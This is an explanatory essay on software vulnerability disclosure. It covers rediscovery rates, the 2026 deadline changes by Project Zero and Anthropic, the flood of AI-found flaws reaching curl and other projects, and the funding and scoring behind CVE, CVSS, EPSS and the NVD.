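*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarizes their 2012 study of attacks from 2008 to 2011, which used data from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They started from a list of published flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched old download records for when those files first appeared. If a file was circulating before the flaw was published, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

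They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before publication, usually against very few targets. Fifteen of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Criminals also quickly took up flaws they had not used before. For 42 per cent of those they eventually exploited, attacks began within 30 days of publication.

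These results show that publishing a flaw can spread its use from a few attackers to many, but not how much harm a missed deadline causes. Bilge and Dumitras did not separate flaws that had a patch on publication day from those that did not, and they measured growth by counting distinct malicious files rather than victims. Criminals often repackage the same attack in many files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. The results also do not show what would have happened to the original targets if the flaws had stayed secret for longer.

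Project Zero argues that publishing a flaw after a vendor misses the deadline does little damage. A modern attack usually needs several flaws in sequence, and the team normally publishes only one of them. Attackers skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for the published flaw, and a patch usually arrives soon after the deadline. The argument fits the difficult flaws Project Zero specialises in, and the team published only 60 flaws without a patch between February 2015 and July 2025. But it does not apply to a simple flaw that anyone can exploit after reading a paragraph about it, and Project Zero itself notes that opportunistic attackers wait for such flaws.

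### Does finding flaws reduce the supply?

A more basic objection is that looking for flaws may be a waste of effort. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper he announced in 2004, Eric Rescorla questioned the assumption that each repair leaves attackers with noticeably fewer flaws to find. If it did, the rate at which people find flaws in a given program should fall as the program ages, but his data did not rule out a constant rate. A program with an almost unlimited supply of flaws, like the one in Anderson's calculation, would produce a constant rate. Repairs to such a program would barely hinder attackers, while each announcement would help them attack users who had not yet installed the patch.

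In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years and traced each flaw to the version that introduced it. This let them examine old code separately, since flaws introduced by new code can hide progress in the rest. Of the lines in the latest version, 61 per cent had been there since the start of the study, and that original code contained 62 per cent of the reported flaws. People found flaws in it less and less often, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. But the decline was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the original flaws that they eventually reported.

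In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, although current developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The evidence therefore favours the view that repairs can deplete the supply of vulnerabilities, at least in these two well-maintained projects. Rescorla's doubt is still reasonable for a product whose vendor adds code faster than anyone examines it.

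### Why rediscovery decides the matter

Even if software contains a limited number of flaws, fixing one protects users only from attackers who know about it or would have found it. The case for secrecy rests on the assumption that few attackers would find the flaw. Rescorla (2004) acknowledged on a mailing list that the value of finding flaws depends partly on how likely attackers are to find them independently.

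In a reply on Bugtraq, Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla's paper assumed a very low, if not zero, chance of rediscovery for most bugs. Two later studies tried to measure that chance, and their results differ by a factor of about three.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, used a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits to check which of the flaws other people had found. For a given collection of flaws, outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent within a year.

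*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

The difference is not surprising, because a group that collects exploits wants flaws that will stay secret, so its collection probably contains unusually obscure ones. Public bug trackers contain many flaws found by people who use similar tools on the same popular products. Neither study directly measured the chance that an attacker finds a flaw after a defender has reported it, which is what the case for a deadline depends on. Ablon and Bogart could miss rediscoveries by attackers who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws, which attackers rarely do.

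For a rough comparison, suppose that people rediscover flaws at a constant rate. If a share *r* of flaws is found again within a year, the share found again within *d* days is

1 − (1 − r)^(d/365)

At RAND's rate, the risk that a flaw is found again during a 90-day embargo is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4 per cent. Herr and colleagues' estimates give 4 to 5 per cent. The last row of the table is based on a purely illustrative assumption that half of all flaws are found again within 90 days.

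| Rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Herr and colleagues, 15% a year | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Herr and colleagues, 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Illustration, 50% in 90 days | 21% | 37% | 50% |

At RAND's rate, shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery for every hundred flaws. Even at 20 per cent a year, it prevents fewer than four. Vendors in Schoen's data took 52 days on average to fix a flaw even in the best year, and the gain is small if the shorter deadline forces the finder to publish many flaws without a patch. In the illustrative case, the same change prevents 29 rediscoveries per hundred flaws, so a finder could reasonably accept publishing many more flaws unpatched. The comparison is crude because publication exposes a flaw to every attacker, while a rediscovery may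 involve only one attacker, or a defender who reports the flaw.

The assumption of a constant rate probably understates the early risk. Herr and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of Android vulnerabilities were rediscovered within 60 days and 20 per cent within 90, with little increase over the next month. Several people may examine the same code at the same time, perhaps because of a new tool or a similar flaw published recently. If so, the first weeks of an embargo are the most dangerous, and a deadline of 60 or 90 days comes too late to prevent much of the rediscovery.

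### The changes of November 2026

From 2021 Project Zero followed a policy it called "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the fix. Vendors had seven days to fix flaws that attackers were already using. Willis expected the team to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but it never did.

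In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product were affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. Willis explained that companies often build products from another vendor's code and are slow to pass on its fixes, so an early warning would help them prepare. The security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but worried that notices that didn't indicate severity would cause needless panic. Schneier (2025) also pointed out that Google has a conflict of interest, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Project Zero applies the same deadlines to Google, which reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

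*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team already published most unfixed flaws on day 90, so the immediate change is that vendors lose the grace period and the extra 30 days after a fix. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) instead stresses the unfixed flaws.

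The first stage is more lenient for fast vendors. Project Zero gave the example of a flaw fixed on day 47, whose details the team would have published on day 77 under the old policy but now holds until day 90. Details come out sooner only when a vendor takes more than 60 days to release a fix. The team tried essentially the same rule in 2020 and found that it had no significant effect on vendors, so any new pressure will come from the later cuts.

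Silvanovich gives three reasons, all connected with large language models. First, attackers can use the models to find flaws faster, and different people are more likely to find the same flaw. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for a month after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. Third, Project Zero now finds so many flaws that it can no longer negotiate over each one. With a fixed date, both the team and the vendors can automate the process.

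Vendors raised three objections when the team consulted them:

- An immediate cut would give attackers unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes.
- Vendors might fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of more severe ones from other finders.
- Vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts. This addresses the first objection and part of the third, but not the second, which will become more serious as the deadlines shorten. Vendors also still have a great deal to do in just over a year. Schoen's figures for browsers show where they might save time. Between 2019 and 2021, Chrome's developers took an average of 30 days from report to release, while Apple took 73 for WebKit, the engine behind its Safari browser. Apple's developers publicly posted their fixes within 12 days on average, but users then waited another 61 days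 for the release, during which anyone watching the public code could study the flaw. Vendors of products like this would meet a shorter deadline mostly by releasing fixes sooner after writing them.

Project Zero kept a few exceptions. Google's separate policy still covers flaws that attackers are already using. The team may publish early if the details are already public or the vendor asks it to. It may also grant rare extensions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown. It does not adjust the deadline for severity, because Silvanovich argues that attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a minor one. That is a good reason to ignore severity when estimating the chance of rediscovery, but severity also affects how much harm rediscovery causes, and the economic model would include that harm.

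Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the opposite view of severity. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, cut the company's usual 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will also wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero considers such a wait pointless, so the two organisations disagree about how much it still protects users who are slow to update.

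Anthropic argues that earlier policies assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that two finders would rarely discover the same flaw. It believes AI has undermined both assumptions. Models can help prepare a fix, and when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company admits that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers and promises to include a patch or other protection with its reports where possible. It will negotiate a different schedule for flaws that take longer to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure or a shared technical specification. The new limits do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, and the seven-day limit for flaws under active attack stays the same.

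The announcement also revealed that Anthropic had not enforced its existing deadline. It had not yet disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have spared users some harm, but it makes the threat of disclosure less credible, and deadlines depend on that threat. By contrast, Google had extended Project Zero's deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025.

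Neither organisation gave a rate of rediscovery when it announced its new deadlines. Project Zero refers only to an increased risk, and Anthropic says that it is seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". An increase is believable, because many people now search the same code with similar models, but its size matters a great deal. If the rate had doubled from Herr and colleagues' upper estimate to 40 per cent a year, the risk over 90 days would still be only about 12 per cent, and a 30-day embargo would reduce it to about 4 per cent. Both organisations could provide better evidence by publishing how often a vendor had already heard of a flaw from someone else, and how many days apart the two reports arrived.

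## What happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them?

A disclosure deadline can make a vendor start work sooner, but it does not give the vendor more engineers. In 2026, AI models began to find real flaws in widely used software faster than many projects could check and repair them.

### False reports and true ones

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Apple and Microsoft include it in their operating systems, and thousands of other programs use its code. Daniel Stenberg, who has maintained it since the 1990s, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). A small team looks after it.

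The curl team's first problem was false reports. curl had run a bug bounty for seven years. According to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, the bounty paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries. During 2025, people increasingly submitted long, plausible reports, written by language models, about flaws that did not exist. Developers call these reports "slop". Such a report takes almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer may spend hours showing that it is wrong.

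According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, in what Stenberg called "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

AI tools had already proved useful when people used them more carefully. By October 2025 the maintainers had worked through 809 possible problems found by two such tools. Stenberg reported in an email of 17 October 2025 that about 15 per cent were real and that the team had fixed them.

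Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop stopped being a problem in March 2026, but that the number of reports doubled from its 2025 level. Maintainers confirmed 15 to 16 per cent as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI tools became common, and many more reports described ordinary bugs. Better models probably explain why reports became both more numerous and more accurate. Ending the bounty removed a reward for guessing, but that cannot explain both changes. In an informal poll, developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

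By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. He added that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

The project normally announces confirmed flaws with its next release. The table combines Stenberg's emails of 11 April, 18 April, 5 June and 12 June 2026 with his announcement of the October release.

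| Date in 2026 | Confirmed flaws waiting | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 3 | 29 April |
| 18 April | 6 | 29 April |
| 5 June | 13 | 24 June |
| 12 June | 18 | 24 June |
| Early October | 22 | 14 October |

Maintainers clear the queue at each release, so these figures reflect flaws arriving faster rather than neglect. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November, the team had confirmed 81, as many as the bug bounty had produced in seven years.

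Once reports arrive faster than a team can handle them, even a small shortfall builds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can deal with 25 reports a month and receives 30. After *n* months the backlog is 5*n* reports, and a new report has to wait

5n / 25 = n / 5 months

before anyone looks at it. After five months the wait is a month, so a 30-day deadline expires before work begins. A 90-day deadline fails in the same way after 15 months. If the team then grows enough to handle 30 reports a month, the backlog stops growing but does not shrink.

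curl's maintainers reduced the load in two unusual ways. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg wrote that they recovered their energy and returned to neglected work, and he knew of no harm to users, though he admitted that it was too early to be sure. The pause did nothing to stop people finding flaws, and he expected a rush of saved-up reports in August.

On 26 October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public as soon as someone reported them. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below "high" severity, so curl now handles few privately. For the rest, it has moved close to full disclosure because it lacks the staff for anything else. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit flaws, but he hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. Many already help after publication by running their models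 over each new patch to look for similar mistakes.

### What Google found

Public disclosures have grown similarly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) summarises the results in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The monthly number of vulnerabilities disclosed with CVE numbers rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Nobody can say exactly how much of the increase AI caused, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

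Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google rated 39 per cent of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58 per cent as medium, compared with 69 and 28 per cent of the rest. About 3 per cent of each group was rated above medium, so AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous. Google's researchers think the two groups differ largely because research programmes tend to aim AI tools at infrastructure and other sensitive code.

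Attackers used only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But they exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of the year, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that already had a patch, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits. These flaws make up only a narrow majority of the growth, because zero-day exploitation also rose from 8 flaws a month to 11, which accounts for about three of the seven extra flaws a month.

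An AI agent built by Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week. A defender had found the flaw first, but customers who had not installed the patch were still in danger.

Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that the security company VulnCheck found a similarly low exploitation rate. These rates suggest that the average flaw is unlikely to be exploited, but this saves maintainers little work because nobody knows in advance which few flaws attackers will use.

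### Reported and repaired

AI developers now report very large numbers of flaws. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of flaws its models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without outside review. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the May figures.

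| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. Some reports were too recent for maintainers to have finished a patch, and Anthropic may not know of every patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so the May figure may be too high. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of more than 4,000.

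Anthropic also has a backlog. It describes human review as the step that limits its output, and it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. When the list of candidate flaws stood at 23,019, VulnCheck warned that other researchers would probably find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and that attackers might too. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits from concern about them, but its reasoning is sound because an unreported flaw is no safer than one a maintainer has yet to fix.

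### OpenAI's five stages

In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. Another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies spent two months preparing a response, from which OpenAI drew a general plan. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

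1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by using frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect others get a head start, for example to adapt the fix to older versions or write filters that block attacks.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
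5. After the patch is released, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

An organisation hears early if it can protect others, needs time to prepare and can keep a secret. The maintainers have the final word. This is a clear improvement on Intel's handling of Spectre and Meltdown, but each stage adds people who might leak the secret. The companies tried to keep the PHP flaws quiet until patches were ready, and Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they "almost pulled it off". He calls the process a model in some ways but says it broke down at release, when companies scrambled to install the patches. Many sites had gone offline as a precaution.

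The plan also takes a lot of work. A coalition spent two months dealing with two flaws, and OpenAI expects similar discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months". The plan is meant for critical flaws that affect many products, so it offers little to a maintainer with forty minor reports to read.

### Sharing the work

Finders can take on more of the work themselves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in which security engineers review AI findings before passing them to maintainers, and also help write the fixes. Trail of Bits, the consultancy that supplies the engineers, reported hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes from the first week in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). At curl, one engineer found 22 issues in a week. By 12 June the maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability, so expert review evidently still left them plenty to assess.

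Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches important open-source projects for free. It found curl's worst flaw in years, which the maintainers confirmed within hours of receiving the report on 15 September. After curl enrolled in the service, Anthropic sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain so trivial.

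Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they examined, while curl accepted 11 per cent of this batch as vulnerabilities. The two figures cover different findings, and the reviewers' figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer may decide not to fix. curl has also raised its threshold. Still, the gap shows that much of the remaining work is judging whether a real defect could hurt anyone, which depends on how people use the program.

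Many of the 45 reports came with a proposed patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. Stenberg still asks finders to include a patch, because one that is 80 per cent complete saves time. He also asks anyone with several findings to check how the project wants to receive them, perhaps gradually. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which maintainers checked AI findings themselves and disclosed them on their own schedule. Nearly all the maintainers welcomed this. An agreed pace prevents exhaustion, but it leaves unreported flaws open for longer, which is safe only if other people rarely find the same flaws.

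Fully automated repair would help more, and AI systems can already do part of it. By its own count, AISLE's system originated 24 changes to curl. But writing the code is often a small part of the job. curl's maintainers shortened their release cycle by two weeks for the flaw reported on 15 September, but still took 29 days to release the fix, to avoid introducing new mistakes. Users then had to install it. OpenAI has suggested permanent, internet-wide scanning that would alert the owners of vulnerable systems or patch them directly. This could nearly close the patch gap, but direct patching would require the authority to change other people's machines, and one bad patch could break many of them.

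### Why people remain in the process

The Linux distributor Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) that disclosure still needs a process driven by people and based on trust, however quickly AI finds flaws and creates exploits. The curl reports support the need for people, since maintainers had to separate five vulnerabilities from 40 other findings. The PHP response required trust because companies, volunteers and governments had to share details that any of them could have leaked.

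Attackers do not wait for human review. A process that depends on reviewers protects users only if it has enough reviewers, and paying for them remains a problem. During curl's July pause, Stenberg continued to serve customers with support contracts, which gave worried companies a reason to buy one, but none did. This is the incentive problem that Anderson described.

Spending more on finding flaws will therefore do little for users unless some of the money also pays for reviewing and repairing them and releasing the fixes. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of its programme than the number of confirmed flaws. Similarly, any system that invites reports of danger is useful only to the extent that people can act on those reports.

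## Why does security need common names, scores and rules?

People can act on a report only if they can tell which flaw it concerns, and in the 1990s they often could not. For example, phf, a sample program that came with early web servers and looked up names in a directory, let outsiders run commands on the server. CERT/CC filed the flaw under "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code", IBM's response team used "ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1", and a Bugtraq thread was titled "PHF Attacks - Fun and games for the whole family". An administrator with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw.

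In January 1999, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a research contractor, proposed a common list of vulnerabilities. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened that September with 321 entries, and the phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. Each entry held little more than a number, a short description and some references, which made the list easier for competing companies to adopt.

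MITRE could not number every flaw itself as the list grew. More than 450 organisations now act as numbering authorities, mostly vendors that number the flaws in their own products. MITRE and a few others handle products that no other authority covers.

This arrangement can handle the volume but produces uneven records. Some authorities put several flaws under one number, so a customer who has fixed one of them may appear to have fixed them all. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September show the board preparing to make "one vulnerability per number" compulsory, with penalties that could end in expulsion. The minutes for 19 August show the board discussing a pilot scheme for frontier AI researchers to act as numbering authorities, with open questions that included duplicate findings and who gets the credit.

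### Following one flaw

Log4j is a free library that programs written in Java use to keep logs. Until December 2021, it treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it, so an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log the right message. Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba's cloud security team, reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Apache, a numbering authority, reserved CVE-2021-44228 two days later. By the time the record became public on 10 December, exploits were circulating and the press was calling the flaw Log4Shell.

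Log4j was built into thousands of other products, often without their owners' knowledge. With a shared number, vendor advisories, scanners and government warnings could all refer to the same flaw. Apache's first fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own number, CVE-2021-45046, so that companies could check whether they had dealt with both.

Log4Shell received the highest possible severity score, 10.0, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the system. In version 3.1, which was current at the time, an analyst answers questions about the flaw, and each answer stands for a number. Four of the answers describe how easy the flaw is to exploit. An attacker can reach Log4Shell over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no account on the system (0.85), and does not need a user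 to click on anything (0.85). The formula multiplies them:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

Three more answers describe the damage to the secrecy, the integrity and the availability of data. Log4Shell rates "high" on all three, and each "high" counts as 0.56:

1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915

If the damage stopped at the vulnerable program, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.9, and the total would be 9.8. But Log4Shell also endangers other parts of the system. For such flaws a slightly different formula gives an impact of 6.0, and the sum is then raised by 8 per cent:

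1.08 × (3.9 + 6.0) ≈ 10.7

The scale stops at 10, so the score is 10.0. A contained flaw that did need a click would score 8.8.

Experts chose the multipliers by judgement rather than from data about attacks, and analysts can disagree about how to rate a flaw. The score for Apache's incomplete fix rose from 3.7 to 9.0 within days, after researchers found that attackers could do more than crash the program. In 2023 the US National Vulnerability Database gave 9.8 to an old curl bug whose main effect was a wrong waiting time between retries, then cut the score to 3.3 after Daniel Stenberg protested. The curl project soon became a numbering authority, partly to keep control of such records. Version 4.0 of CVSS, published in November 2023, replaced the formula with expert rankings of groups of similar flaws, so it still depends on judgement.

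The last step for Log4Shell was the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the US government's civilian networks, had started this list a month earlier. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. CISA added Log4Shell on 10 December and gave federal agencies until 24 December to deal with it.

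### Severity is not likelihood

CVSS describes how bad an attack would be and how easy it appears, but not whether anyone wants to carry it out. Criminals may ignore a severe flaw in a rarely used product but use a moderate one in a popular product to complete an attack that combines several flaws. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, concluded that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking them at random.

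The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model learns from past attacks which features predict exploitation, such as the vendor, the type of flaw and whether an exploit is public, and updates every score daily. FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Over the following 30 days, its partners' sensors detected attempts to exploit 3,852 of them, or 2.8 per cent.

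| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws covered | Fixes that dealt with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

If a company fixed flaws at random, 2.8 per cent of its fixes would deal with an exploited flaw, so the CVSS rule is only slightly better than chance. The EPSS rule takes about a twentieth of the work but misses roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, twice as many as the CVSS rule. A company that cannot accept this has to choose a lower threshold and fix more flaws.

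Some of the model's advantage comes from FIRST training and grading it on the same kind of sensor data. Those sensors rarely detect attacks on a handful of targets, like most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found. A low monthly chance of exploitation can also become a much higher one over a year. If a flaw has a steady 2 per cent chance of exploitation each month, its chance over a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. EPSS is therefore useful for deciding which patch to install first, but a low score is a poor reason never to install one. The KEV list gives more certain evidence of exploitation, but it is always late because a flaw can be added only after somebody has been attacked.

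### One list, one payer

All these tools depend on CVE numbers, which depend on a single contract between MITRE and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said that losing CVE would be "like tearing out the card catalog from every library at once", eSecurity Planet reported. About a day later, CISA took up an option on the contract, which The Stack understood would extend it by only 11 months.

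Others had already begun preparing to do without the programme. Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the work. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised system in which organisations issue their own numbers. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. In May 2025 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, opened a vulnerability database that a 2022 EU law had called for.

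These alternatives could bring back the problem of 1999. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* warns that defenders would again have to work out which flaw an alert refers to. This has not happened so far, mainly because the European database builds on CVE numbers instead of competing with them. But CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages.

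As of late 2026, the US government still pays for CVE, as it has since 1999, and MITRE still runs it. The funding appears safer now. CVE's board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CSO Online's sources say the programme has a protected line in CISA's budget. Neither the government nor MITRE has published the price, though a commentator for Energy Central cited hearsay figures of $44 million to $57 million a year. MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of the board. The board's 24 members include three CISA officials, Art Manion and people from companies such as Microsoft and Panasonic, but it mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

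CISA argues that it should stay in charge because private stewards would put shareholders ahead of national security. That is a reasonable objection to putting a company in charge, but the CVE Foundation is a non-profit, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants governments, charities and industry to share the cost and control. CISA itself promised in September 2025 to look for "potential mechanisms for diversified funding", according to The Record. The prospect of stable funding has meanwhile weakened the push for a rival. Pete Allor, a co-founder and board member of the foundation, suggested to CSO Online that he would rather use the existing system, with some control over it, than fight it.

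Congress may write CISA's role in the CVE programme into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials replied that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make another lapse less likely, but it would also tie the CVE list more closely to an agency that has lost money and staff. Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's vulnerability response chief and one of its members on the CVE board, is among those leaving (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

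### Numbers without details

To know whether it has a problem, a company needs more than a CVE number. It needs to know which versions of which products are affected and how severe the flaw is. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which picks up new CVE records within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). Analysts then add these details, and many commercial scanners rely on their work.

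In early 2024 the analysts fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* puts the backlog at about 17,000 records that August and 25,000 by March 2025. NIST (2026) says its staff completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. VulnCheck figures published by The Hacker News (2026) suggest that only about 14,000 of these were for flaws numbered in 2025. If both counts are right, most of the records completed that year were for older flaws.

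On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to cover every flaw. It now prioritises flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges. Most of the old backlog moved into a "Not Scheduled" category. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 new CVE records for 2026. Even at its record pace, NIST could complete fewer than half.

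These priorities are sensible, but they favour the needs of the US government. A hospital in Portugal or a small manufacturer may depend on software that no federal agency uses. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. This avoids duplicate work, but a vendor's rating of its own flaw often goes unchecked, and vendors are tempted to understate the severity.

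CISA has responded by asking for better records at the source. In September 2026 it published a plan for a "Quality Era", covering governance, participation, infrastructure and the records themselves. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, as saying he supported all of it, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". He complained that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable product name, which a scanner needs to match the flaw to the software on a computer, and that nothing in the plan would change this. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said the programme could already measure much of what the plan calls quality but does not publish the results.

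The Institute for Security and Technology proposes one global catalogue for names, with national or regional programmes handling everything built on them. The record since 2024 supports this division. Vulnerabilities kept receiving numbers despite the scare, but the more laborious work of adding details broke down. Countries can share that work or do it differently and still use the same names.

### Rules for conduct

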